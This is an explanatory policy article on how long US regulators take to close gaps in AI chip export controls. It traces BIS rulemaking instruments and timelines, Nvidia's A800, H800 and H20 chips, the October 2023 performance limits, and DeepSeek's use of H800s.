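# How long regulators take to close gaps in AI chip export controls

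## How US export controls are written and changed

Export controls are laws that bar companies from sending certain goods, software or technology abroad without the government's permission. The United States has long applied them to weapons and to civilian goods with military uses. In October 2022 it extended them to the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI), to keep the most capable ones out of China.

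Export controls on AI chips have gaps, which are legal ways to obtain computing power that officials meant to deny. A designer can sell a chip that falls just below the limit, a blacklisted company can buy through an unlisted subsidiary, and a Chinese firm can rent time on chips in a data centre outside China. Smuggling is a separate problem because it breaks an existing rule. While a gap stays open, the control denies less than it appears to, so any estimate of when the control begins to work should include the months or years it takes to close the gap. That time depends heavily on how American officials write and change the rules.

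### Licences and review policy

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on "dual-use" goods, those with both civilian and military applications. Its Export Administration Regulations (EAR) list the controlled items and the destinations, buyers and uses for which an exporter needs a licence. Under a foreign direct product rule, BIS also claims authority over an item made abroad if its production involves certain American technology, software or equipment. BIS asserted this authority over Dutch machines for printing chips until the Dutch government adopted comparable controls, according to *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

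An exporter that needs a licence applies to BIS, which refers the application to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. Each department recommends approval, denial or return without action, and disagreements go to a dispute resolution process. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, describes these steps in its audit *Export Controls* (2025).

Licence review policy determines how officials treat an application, and BIS can change it without changing which exports need a licence. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse an application unless the applicant gives them a reason to approve it. Under case-by-case review, they start with no presumption either way. On 15 January 2026, BIS published a rule in the government's daily journal, the Federal Register (2026), that moved exports to China of Nvidia's H200 chip, its equivalents and weaker chips from a presumption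 of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions such as testing by an independent American laboratory. The exports still required a licence. BIS expected the change to bring about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they do not expect a refusal.

Officials can use licensing to allow or block a trade without changing the list of controlled goods. Slow review of a licence application can have much the same effect as a refusal. In a March 2026 CSIS survey of semiconductor and information technology companies, 56% of respondents reported licence reviews averaging more than 180 days, and 33% reported waits of more than 300 days. The survey covered export licences in general, so it is only a rough guide to review times for AI chips.

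### The instruments, from fastest to slowest

BIS can act fastest by sending an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that a given product or customer now needs a licence, without amending the published regulations. CSIS describes these letters as typically narrow and stop-gap, and criticises the Trump administration for using letters on chip-design software and ethane, a raw material for plastics, as bargaining chips in 2025. The government lifted the software controls a few weeks later. A letter binds only the company that receives it, so a competitor with a similar product can keep selling until it gets a letter too.

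Published guidance is nearly as quick. BIS posts answers to common questions or notices explaining how it interprets existing rules. Guidance cannot add requirements that are not in the regulations, and companies may dispute BIS's interpretation, but it can still have large effects. In May 2025, after the Commerce Department clarified how its rules applied to Huawei's Ascend chips, China stopped all rare earth exports.

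BIS can also add names to the Entity List, its list of organisations that may not be sent specified goods without a licence. Several departments decide on additions together, and BIS then publishes a short rule with the names. By CSIS's count, BIS added about 10 Chinese companies a year from 2014 to 2018, about 50 a year from 2019 to 2022, 154 in 2023 and 264 in 2024. Many of the additions concerned evasion of controls on Russia, not AI chips.

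BIS normally changes the regulations for everyone by issuing an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately or on a stated date, and takes public comments afterwards. It used this type of rule for the October 2022 chip controls, their October 2023 revision, and the November 2026 rule on remote use of chips.

When BIS uses a proposed rule, it publishes a draft and collects comments before issuing a binding rule. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires notice and comment for one class of controls, those on "emerging and foundational technologies" under section 1758. Consultation can take years. BIS first tried to control certain cybersecurity products in 2015, but the White House did not clear an interim final rule on them until October 2021, according to *OMB Approves BIS Information Security Controls Interim Final Rule* (2021), a post on Chemical Facility Security News, a blog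 that follows federal rulemaking. Agreement with other governments is slow too. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international forum for dual-use controls, takes three years on average to produce a new or revised control, and any member can block one.

A statute is usually the slowest instrument, since both houses of Congress have to pass it and the president has to sign it. Only a statute can change BIS's own powers, as the 2018 Act did. Congress passed the Act as part of that year's defence bill.

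### The path of a rule

The Administrative Procedure Act requires most American agencies to publish a proposed rule, take comments on it, and wait 30 days after publishing the final text before it takes effect. Section 1762 of the 2018 Act, now in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, exempts export controls from these requirements and from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions for judicial review. The section still requires the president to notify a Senate and a House committee in advance of any proposed amendment to the EAR and explain the reasons for it, but it sets no waiting period after the notice.

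Companies have objected to the way the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses this freedom. BIS received 43 comments on the October 2022 rule and answered them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Some commenters wanted BIS to consult before publishing, to avoid unintended consequences. One who had dealt with BIS shortly after the rule came out said it "did not seem ready to advise the public on its own rule". BIS agreed that prior comment is useful but said urgent security concerns had ruled it out. It also argued that if the rule had taken effect six months after publication, Chinese buyers could have used the time to acquire chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers.

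That argument is sound but incomplete. The commenters also have a point, because a rule drafted without outside readers is more likely to contain mistakes, including gaps. BIS did consult its technical advisory committees, which include industry experts, before October 2022.

Without a comment period, most of the delay occurs before anyone outside government sees the text. Export Administration, the unit of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that also handles licences, normally drafts the rule, and other departments then review it. Neither step leaves public dates. BIS does not always write the rule itself. Its announcement *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the November 2026 rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff.

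The draft then goes to the White House, where the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews any rule that counts as "significant" under Executive Order 12866. This step does leave dates:

- The cybersecurity rule of 2021 spent 27 days there, from 17 September to 14 October.
- A rule on quantum computers and chipmaking tools took 63 days, from 11 June to 13 August 2024, by the dates in Chemical Facility Security News' *OMB Approves New BIS IFR on Advanced Technology Export Controls* (2024). BIS issued it only in September, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies* records.
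- A rule on laboratory equipment took 79 days, from 23 September to 11 December 2025, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *OMB Approves BIS Bio-Lab Equipment Final Rule* (2025). A long shutdown of the federal government fell in that period.

These three reviews suggest a wait of roughly one to three months, but the sample is small and none of the rules dealt mainly with AI chips. The wait can be much longer when the policy is unsettled. A rule to rescind parts of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025, reached the White House on 26 February 2026, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) reported. The formal rescission came almost nine months later, as part of the broader rule of November 2026.

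Minor changes can avoid this review. The January 2026 rule on the H200 counted as significant. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which BIS published in November 2026, extended the pause in another control by two months and did not count as significant.

Publication follows quickly after clearance. BIS docket numbers appear to begin with a date, and if they do, the last stage before publication took 12 days for the October 2023 rule, three for the January 2026 rule and 13 for the prolongation. BIS often releases the text before it is in print. It released the first chip rule on 7 October 2022, and the Federal Register published it on 13 October. Early access usually comes through public inspection, in which the Federal Register's office displays the document some days before publication. The November 2026 rule went on display on the 16th,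 then appeared in print and took effect on the 19th, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

BIS can also choose a later effective date. It delayed most of the October 2023 rule by 30 days, to 17 November, which was 23 days after the Federal Register printed it.

### The regulator's share of the delay

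Six events define the regulator's part of the delay: a gap appears, officials notice it, they decide to act, BIS publishes a text, the text takes effect, and any grace provisions expire.

The time between when a gap appears and when officials discover it is the hardest interval to measure. Officials may learn of a new chip from its maker, intelligence or the press, and they may know for months before anyone says so publicly. The first official statement therefore shows only that they knew by that date.

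Deciding to act may take longer than writing the rule, for reasons that have little to do with procedure. According to CSIS, the US government effectively paused every export control action that might seem to affect China after American and Chinese negotiators met in Busan at the end of October 2025. A gap could stay open through such a pause even if officials understood it well. When records show when officials learned of a gap, a long wait before the rule is published suggests that they hesitated in this way or drafted slowly, but outsiders often can't tell which.

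Some rules give companies time to comply. The November 2026 rule has a conditional 30-day allowance for goods already in transit. Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The notice that the Bureau of Industry and Security posted for the AI Diffusion Rule gave companies longer, with 120 days from publication to comply and a year for some provisions.

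Two measures are useful for comparing gaps. The **open period** runs from the first lawful use of a gap to the date its closure takes effect. It excludes grace provisions because they extend lawful use for only some parties. The **update interval** is the time between one revision of a control and the next revision that concerns the same gap.

The time a gap stays open can differ considerably from the interval between rule updates. If a company needs five months to design a chip for a gap, the open period starts five months into the update interval. If a revision addresses the gap but fails to close it, the open period continues into the next interval. When BIS revised the chip rules in October 2023, the press expected further updates at least once a year, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. If BIS had updated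 the rules exactly once a year, a gap appearing at a random moment would have stayed open for six months on average before the next revision. But chip designers can start work the day BIS publishes new limits, so the gaps they create will tend to open early in the yearly interval and stay open for most of it. Any delay before the revision takes effect adds to that time.

Chips that a Chinese company bought lawfully before a gap closed keep working afterwards, so a company with a large stock may not feel the closure for a year or more. This delay needs to be counted separately from the time regulators take to close the gap. Regulators still influence it, because a longer open period or longer notice lets companies buy more chips. Smuggling and slow enforcement can also keep chips reaching Chinese companies after a rule is in force, and those delays need to be counted separately too.

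### Staff and budget

GAO found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, a rise of 52% after inflation, while its funded posts rose from 403 to 585. Export Administration, the unit that writes the rules, grew by only one post, from 217 to 218. More than half of the new posts went to an office that BIS set up to protect American communications and technology supply chains, for example from Chinese software in cars. Export Enforcement, the investigative arm, grew from 171 posts to 247.

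BIS processed 24,782 licence applications in 2013 and 37,943 in 2023. That is about 114 per Export Administration post in 2013 and 174 in 2023, using the 2024 headcount for the later figure. Additions to the Entity List rose from 185 to 465 a year. The same unit reviews licences and drafts rules, so licensing work may have taken time away from rule-writing, though GAO did not measure this.

The administration has recently requested much more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) than Congress has granted. For fiscal 2026, it asked for $303 million and 830 posts, including 19 for specialised engineers (BIS, *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request*, 2025). Congress enacted $235 million, and BIS wants $450 million for fiscal 2027, according to *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* by Torres (2026), a trade lawyer. The new request would bring the bureau to 1,077 posts (Sandler, Travis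 & Rosenberg, *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*).

Most of that money is for catching people who break existing rules. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his July testimony to a House committee as head of BIS, Kessler (2026) said that enforcement officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. He asked to increase enforcement posts from 299 to 669, the budget from $122 million to $301 million, and officials abroad from 25 to 65. He also sought 38 more posts and $11.7 million for Export Administration to hire engineers and technical experts whose assessments would support enforcement cases.

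More investigators could shorten the time it takes to notice a gap, since people who trace chips will find lawful routes as well as unlawful ones. They seem less likely to speed up drafting, and they would not speed up a decision that the White House is putting off. There is also no good estimate of how many people the work requires. BIS last carried out a bureau-wide workforce plan in 2016, and when GAO asked for the model behind its more recent staffing figures, BIS did not provide it.

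## The A800 and H800, and the new performance limits of October 2023

The first major gap in the chip controls appeared within weeks of the October 2022 rule. The rule set two performance limits, and a chip needed a licence for China only if it reached both. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, took two chips that reached both limits, slowed one feature of each, and sold the modified versions to Chinese customers as the A800 and the H800. Officials seem to have understood the problem by December 2022, but they did not publish a fix until October 2023.

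### The limits of October 2022

The first limit was on how fast a chip calculates. To put different number formats on one scale, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) multiplied the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the length in bits of the numbers involved, and set the limit at 4,800. A chip reaches it with 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. AI developers use short numbers like these because they save time and memory with little loss of accuracy.

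The second limit applied to how fast a chip can exchange data with other chips. BIS set it at 600 gigabytes per second, counting traffic in both directions over every connection except those to the chip's working memory. This rate matters because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips constantly pass intermediate results to each other, so slow links leave them idle more of the time.

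Requiring both conditions kept the control narrow. The fastest graphics cards for video games can also pass 4,800, but they lack fast links to other chips, so the second condition left them out. But a manufacturer could also escape the control by falling short on either measure. In the rule, BIS invited comments on whether "a broader or different scope of control" was warranted.

Both limits sit very close to the specifications of Nvidia's A100, which scores 4,992 on the first measure and whose main links carry exactly 600 gigabytes per second. On 26 August 2022, six weeks before BIS released the rule, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to send the A100 and the forthcoming H100 to China or Russia. The requirement also covered any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and chip-to-chip transfer rate, according to the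 company's disclosure to investors, which appears in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* (2022). Nvidia therefore knew in August that a chip had to meet both conditions to be covered. It also had a strong reason to look for a way around them, since the requirement put about $400 million of sales at risk, as Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* (2022) reported.

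### How Nvidia altered finished chips

Officials expected the controls to leave Chinese customers with the V100, a much slower Nvidia chip from 2017. Gregory Allen, who runs the AI centre at CSIS and previously worked on AI strategy at the Defense Department, heard this from government sources and reported it in *DeepSeek*, his testimony to the House Science Committee (Allen, 2025). His sources said officials had considered that Nvidia might make a chip for China that was above one limit and below the other, but assumed this would take several years, as developing an AI chip usually does.

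Nvidia made the A800 by disabling part of the A100, so it didn't need to develop a new chip. Manufacturing defects are common in chips this large, so Nvidia designs them with spare capacity and a way to switch off faulty parts after production by blowing fuses, tiny connections inside the chip that break permanently. Blowing fuses can also switch off parts that work, and Nvidia used this to lower the A100's transfer rate without reducing its processing power. An A100 has twelve high-speed links of 50 gigabytes per second each, for a total of 600. An A800 has eight working links, for a total of 400.

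A permanent change also fit the rule, which covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the listed transfer rate. If Nvidia had slowed the links with software that a customer could remove, the chip would probably still have needed a licence.

The officials erred by estimating how long a new design would take without asking how quickly Nvidia could change an existing one. Chip companies routinely sell partly disabled versions of their products, so the method was well known. Either nobody on BIS's advisory committees raised the possibility beforehand, or someone did and BIS did not change the rule.

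The main dates are as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 August 2022 | The government tells Nvidia that it needs a licence for the A100 and H100 |
| 7 October 2022 | BIS releases the rule with the two limits |
| 21 October 2022 | The limits take effect |
| 7 November 2022 | Nvidia publicly confirms the A800 |
| By December 2022 | Officials recognise the problem, according to Allen's sources |
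| 21 March 2023 | Reuters reports the H800, a slowed version of the H100 |
| 17 October 2023 | BIS releases new limits that cover both chips |
| 23 October 2023 | The government applies the new limits to Nvidia's data-centre chips at once |
| 17 November 2023 | The new limits take effect for everyone else |

Nvidia confirmed the A800 to Reuters about ten weeks after the August notice and said the chip had gone into production in the third quarter. If it meant the calendar quarter, production began before BIS released the rule.

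The October 2023 rules took effect for some Nvidia chips after only six days of the planned 30-day delay. (The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), gives 16 November as the effective date, but the Federal Register text gives 17 November.) In a securities filing on 24 October, Nvidia disclosed that the government had made the licensing requirement effective immediately for its data-centre chips with a score of 4,800 or more, including the A800 and H800. That removed 25 days in which Chinese customers could have stocked up.

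The open period, counted from the first public report of each chip to 23 October 2023, was 350 days for the A800 and 216 days for the H800. The update interval was 375 days. The A800's open period was nearly as long as this interval because Nvidia used the gap so early.

### Ten months between knowledge and action

Noticing the problem took up very little of this delay. Former officials told Allen that by December 2022, at most eight weeks after Nvidia confirmed the A800, it was clear inside the government that sales of the altered chips would defeat the purpose of the policy. The faster H800 entered the Chinese market about three months later, when officials already understood what was wrong with the rule.

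The December date comes from unnamed people recalling events more than two years later, and former officials may have reasons to say they saw the problem early. The date is still easy to believe, because anyone comparing the specifications of the A800 and A100 could see that the two chips calculated at the same speed.

BIS did not explain in the 2023 rule why its review of the controls took so long, but it described some of the work involved. It had first set the comment period to end on 12 December 2022 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022), but later extended it. It then worked "extensively" with its technical advisory committees on a new way to measure chips, and talked to allied governments. BIS also released the chip limits together with new controls on chipmaking equipment. The equipment controls were meant to match Japanese and Dutch restrictions under a January 2023 arrangement,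 according to CSIS's *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls* (2023). Releasing everything together may have delayed the chip limits until the slowest part of the package was ready.

Diplomacy may also have delayed the rule. American officials briefed their Chinese counterparts on the new restrictions beforehand, and the two presidents were due to meet in San Francisco in November 2023. CSIS mentions both facts but doesn't say that either delayed the rule.

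None of this explains why the government did not send Nvidia another letter. It had stopped sales of the A100 that way in August 2022, and it used a notice to stop sales of the A800 and H800 in October 2023. A letter in December 2022 could have ended A800 sales within days and kept the H800 off the market. A letter to Nvidia would not have stopped its competitors, but BIS could also have written to Intel, whose Gaudi2 CSIS lists among the chips that the 2023 rule was aimed at. Since BIS had this faster option, it is hard to blame the ten months on drafting. The administration more likely had not decided how far to go, or preferred to settle everything in one broad rule.

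BIS could have closed the gap with a much simpler rule by deleting the transfer-rate condition. Both chips score above 4,800, so both would then have needed a licence. BIS would have had to deal with the fastest gaming cards separately, as it eventually did. The more complicated part of the 2023 rule was a limit meant to prevent future workarounds. That was worth some extra time, but the delay would have been easier to justify if BIS had stopped the existing sales first.

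The 2023 rule contains one hint that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose its new approach late. A commenter had asked for a clearer definition of the transfer rate, and BIS replied that it "retains this parameter" in the revised entry for AI chips and that its new technical notes would clarify the calculation. But the revised entry has no transfer-rate limit. The reply may be left over from an earlier draft that kept the limit, or it may be a mistake.

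### The limits of October 2023

The new rule dropped the transfer rate and introduced two measures, total processing performance and performance density. The first is a tidier version of the 2022 measure:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate steps a chip can perform each second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is the basic calculation in AI. The industry counts each step as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The exporter adds up the scores of all the processing units on a chip and, if the chip supports several number formats, uses the highest total.

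BIS also settled what "bit length" means. The 2022 rule used the longest input or output of an operation. Many AI chips multiply 16-bit numbers and then keep the running total in 32 bits, so an exporter could arrive at two very different scores for the same chip. The 2023 rule counts only the inputs to the multiplication. Manufacturers also advertise higher speeds for "sparse" data, where the chip can skip zeros, but the score excludes that extra speed.

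The second measure relates a chip's performance to its size:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The applicable area, in square millimetres, includes every die that does calculations and uses non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind found in advanced chips.

BIS used these two measures to define an upper and a lower band. For data-centre chips going to China, the rules were:

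| Band | TPP | Performance density | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Lower | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Notification before export |
| Lower | 1,600 to under 4,800 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Notification before export |

BIS added the density limit because customers could otherwise buy a larger number of small chips and combine them. If Nvidia cut the A100 design in half, each half would have a TPP of 2,496, far below 4,800. But each would also have half the area, so its density would stay at about 6.0 and it would still need a licence.

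A company can avoid both bands by lowering a chip's performance and enlarging its die. A data-centre chip with a TPP just below 2,400 needs a density below 3.2, so its die must be at least 750 square millimetres, which is close to the largest a factory can normally print in one piece. The design is wasteful but possible, and Nvidia soon built the H20 to fit within these limits. The old V100 also falls outside both bands, with a TPP of about 2,000 and a density of about 2.5. The 2023 limits were thus close to what officials had wanted in 2022.

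Under the new notification requirement, exporters have to tell BIS about the chip before the first shipment under a purchase order. BIS and the other export control agencies then have 25 calendar days to decide whether the sale needs a licence. Exporters cannot use this route for military customers. The same procedure applies to gaming chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Chips below that level need no notification if the manufacturer neither designed nor marketed them for data centres.

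For chips in the lower band, this procedure almost eliminates the time officials need to notice a gap, because they hear about a new chip before it ships. It also forces them to decide by a fixed date. Neither benefit applies to chips designed to fall below the band.

The same rule extended the licence requirement to more countries and to buyers whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

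### The four chips under both rules

The A100's score is easy to check. It has 432 tensor cores, the units that do most AI calculations, running at 1.41 billion cycles per second, according to the comparison table in *NVIDIA Hopper GPU Architecture and H100 Accelerator Announced*. Each core can perform 256 multiply-accumulate steps per cycle on 16-bit numbers. Together they perform about 156 trillion steps per second, so:

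TPP = 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992

The die measures 826 square millimetres, which gives a density of 6.04.

The H100 has 528 tensor cores, each of which does twice as much work per cycle as an A100 core. At the provisional clock speed from the chip's announcement, its TPP is about 15,400. Nvidia's final specification for the faster version of the H100 is 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a slightly higher TPP of 15,824. Its die is 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 19.4.

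Under the 2022 rule, the transfer rate included all of a chip's connections except those to memory. The total therefore covers both Nvidia's high-speed links and the ordinary connection between the chip and the rest of the server, which adds 64 gigabytes per second for the A100 and A800, and 128 for the H100 and H800.

| Chip | TPP | Transfer rate (GB/s) | Density | Limits of October 2022 | Limits of October 2023 |
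|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 + 64 = 664 | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 + 64 = 464 | 6.0 | No licence | Licence |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 + 128 = 1,028 | 19.4 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 + 128 = 528 | 19.4 | No licence | Licence |

Officials had expected the 2022 rule to limit China to a chip with a score of about 2,000, but for seven months Chinese companies could lawfully buy one with a score nearly eight times as high. The H800's slower links made it less useful for large training runs but did not reduce its calculating speed.

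The A800 exceeds the TPP limit of 4,800 by only 4%. If Nvidia had slowed the chip by slightly more than that, its TPP would have fallen below the limit and its density would have dropped to about 5.8, just under the density limit. A change this small could have opened another gap for months under the 2022 approach, but under the 2023 rule the slower chip would fall in the lower band, and officials would have 25 days to block it.

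### BIS's reasons and the industry's objections

BIS said it had studied the effects of the 2022 controls using public reporting, comments and intelligence. It learned that some uncontrolled chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to that of the controlled ones. BIS worried that China could use such chips to train advanced models for designing weapons, guiding missiles, planning military operations and carrying out cyberattacks.

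Companies and other groups raised several objections to the 2022 rule, some of them technical. One commenter said the rule was so complicated that only a few specialists could fully understand it, and another said companies would have to analyse or label tens of millions of items. Others pointed out that BIS had not defined an "operation", although its main performance measure depended on the term. BIS rejected the claim that hardly anyone could understand the rule, but it agreed that the measure was ambiguous and rewrote it with help from an advisory committee. Waiting for comments did improve this part of the rule.

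Other objections were about the policy itself. One commenter warned that broad American claims over foreign-made goods would lead manufacturers abroad to stop using American technology. Another said that the 2022 rule had already significantly boosted Chinese suppliers of chipmaking materials. BIS accepted that Chinese companies might try to replace American ones, but said it had concentrated on products that China could not make itself. When BIS released the 2023 rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, repeated the warning that broad controls without allied support would send foreign customers elsewhere.

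These are serious arguments about how much to control, and they may have made the administration more cautious. They are weaker arguments for leaving the A800 and H800 on sale during the review, because BIS had already decided in 2022 that China should not have chips with the performance of an A100, and the A800 calculated just as fast.

### What Chinese companies bought in the meantime

Nobody has published exact sales figures for the two chips. Allen notes that Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China between 31 October 2022 and 31 October 2023. That total includes gaming cards and other products, so A800 and H800 sales must have been lower. At the average rate, ten months of sales to China would come to about $7.5 billion, which is a rough ceiling on sales of the two chips during the wait after December 2022, unless Nvidia's sales were concentrated in the later months.

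Smuggling does not appear to have been a major source of chips at this stage. Allen knew of no public evidence that anyone smuggled Nvidia chips on a large scale before October 2023, but industry sources told him that large operations for smuggling the H100 were running by early 2024. Buyers probably turned to smugglers because they had lost a lawful supply of nearly equivalent chips.

The best-known user of the H800 is DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that the hedge fund High-Flyer founded in 2023. In December 2024, DeepSeek released V3, a model broadly comparable to the best American models from mid-2024. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. That figure excludes the cost of the hundreds of experiments before the final run and of building the data centre.

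DeepSeek had a reason to name the H800 whether or not it used other chips, since admitting to using H100s would have meant admitting that it had broken American law. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous industry sources, estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had at least 10,000 H100s alongside 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s and 10,000 A100s. But the analyst Ben Thompson has pointed out that many of DeepSeek's engineering methods are especially useful on chips with slow links. That is good evidence that DeepSeek worked extensively with H800s, but not that it used them exclusively.

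If DeepSeek's account is accurate, V3 clearly shows the lasting effect of chips bought before a gap closes. The model came out 14 months after the government stopped H800 sales. Allen argues that DeepSeek's success "in large part" reflects the delayed effects of the flawed 2022 controls. The H800 appeared only after officials had recognised the problem. If they had acted before March 2023, DeepSeek could not have bought these chips lawfully.

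It is less clear that DeepSeek needed H800s. High-Flyer had bought more than 10,000 A100s before the controls began. By TPP, an H800 is equivalent to about 3.2 A100s, so training V3 would have taken roughly 8.8 million A100-hours, or 37 days on 10,000 chips. DeepSeek did much of the training in an 8-bit format that the A100 does not support, so the time could double to about 74 days. These estimates leave out differences in memory and the difficulty of running so many chips together, and they assume that High-Flyer needed the A100s for nothing else. Even so, they suggest that DeepSeek could have developed V3 without H800s, but more slowly and at greater cost. The H800's advantage would have been larger for the earlier experiments, which used an unknown amount of computing.

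Many commentators took V3's low training cost as proof that export controls had failed or that developers no longer needed large numbers of advanced chips. Allen sees some merit in the first claim but rejects the second. He cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year. On that trend, someone could be expected to match a mid-2024 model more cheaply by the end of the year, though it was a surprise that a Chinese company did it. DeepSeek's methods would have saved computing on H100s too, so the savings don't measure how much the regulator's delay helped the company.

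The slower links did hold Chinese developers back somewhat. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing to get the same results, and CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* attributes this to using the H800 instead of the H100. He may have meant something broader, because in a July 2024 interview he gave similar figures for Chinese weaknesses in model design and training data. If CSIS is right, the 2022 rule still denied China a good deal of useful computing while the gap was open. But DeepSeek had a strong incentive to engineer around the slow links, and judging by V3, it seems to have recovered much of the loss.

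## The H20: closed by letter, then reopened

On 9 November 2023, SemiAnalysis described the H20, Nvidia's replacement for the H800 in China. The new chip fell just below the limits that BIS had released 23 days earlier. Nvidia sold it without a licence until April 2025, when the US government stopped the sales with a letter. Three months later the government agreed to let sales resume, and in January 2026 it eased restrictions on selling China the H200, which calculates more than six times as fast as the H20.

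| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October 2023 | BIS releases the new limits |
| 9 November 2023 | SemiAnalysis describes the H20 |
| Early 2024 | Nvidia begins selling the H20 in China |
| December 2024 | BIS controls fast memory sold on its own, but not chips that contain it |
| 9 April 2025 | The government tells Nvidia that the H20 needs a licence |
| July 2025 | The government says it will grant licences |
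| 15 January 2026 | BIS moves the H200 to case-by-case review |
| 17 November 2026 | Nvidia says it has stopped shipping licensed data-centre chips to China |

### How narrowly the H20 passed

The H20 performs 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 296 trillion on 8-bit numbers, according to specifications quoted by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that called for a halt to the sales in April 2025. These figures already count two operations per multiply-accumulate step, so:

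TPP = 148 × 16 = 2,368

The 8-bit figure gives the same result. The H20 belongs to the same Hopper generation as the H100, and assuming it has the same die area, 814 square millimetres, its performance density is about 2.9.

| Measure | H20 | Notification required from | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,368 | 2,400 | 1.3% |
| Performance density | 2.9 | 3.2 | 9% |

If Nvidia had made the H20 1.4% faster, it would have had to notify BIS before exporting it, and officials would have had 25 days to demand a licence. Nvidia met the performance density limit by using a very large die and leaving most of its capacity idle.

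The limits did make the H20 a poor chip for training. It calculates at 15% of the H100's speed, so a buyer would need almost seven H20s to match one H100. At the $12,000 price given by the Institute for Progress, they would cost about $80,000. The H20 is only slightly faster than the old V100, which officials had been willing to let China have in 2022.

### Memory bandwidth

Nvidia kept the H20's chip-to-chip links and memory bandwidth fast because the rules limited neither. The 2023 rule had dropped the limit on transfer rates between chips, so the H20 has the H100's full 900 gigabytes per second, more than twice the H800's rate. The rules had never limited memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads data from its own memory. The H20 reads about 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with about 3,350 for the H100.

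Memory bandwidth matters most for inference, which means running a model after training it. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers that the model learned in training. A model with 70 billion parameters in 8-bit format takes up 70 gigabytes, which gives roughly these times per token for a single user:

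| Step | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the parameters | 17.5 milliseconds | 20.9 milliseconds |
| Doing the calculations | 0.5 milliseconds | 0.07 milliseconds |

The chip can calculate while it reads from memory, so the reading time limits its speed, and the H20 generates text about 19% faster than the H100. The Institute for Progress cites a similar estimate from SemiAnalysis, that the H20 is 20% faster at inference.

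The 20% figure doesn't hold for every kind of inference. A chip can serve several users with one pass through the parameters, but each user adds more calculations. In this simplified example, the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 44 simultaneous users. The H100 is also much faster at processing a long prompt, because a chip can work on all the prompt's tokens at once.

Memory became more important with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. The chip stores data about the earlier tokens and rereads it for each new one. It does this separately for each user, so serving more people at once reduces the reading per user by less than before.

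Inference also became a large part of training. In reinforcement learning, the model uses inference to write many attempts at a problem, and the developer scores them and adjusts the model towards the better ones. Developers also use inference to generate artificial training data. A chip that was slow at traditional training could therefore still help a Chinese company build a better model.

BIS set its limits in October 2023, before any of these models came out, so it is hard to fault the bureau for not predicting them. But inference was already a big market. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, estimated in February 2024 that inference made up 40% of the use of the company's chips, up from 10% six or seven years earlier.

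### Seventeen months on sale

The H20's open period was 517 days counting from the first public report to the letter, or about 14 months counting from the first sales in early 2024. Either way, it was longer than the A800's or the H800's, even though BIS had designed the 2023 limits to prevent workarounds.

Officials knew that Nvidia would try again to design a chip around the limits. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned chip companies that if such a chip still enabled AI work, she would control it the next day. The H20 was already public, and it stayed on sale for another 16 months. Her department may have decided that the chip was too slow to worry about, which would have been reasonable at the time.

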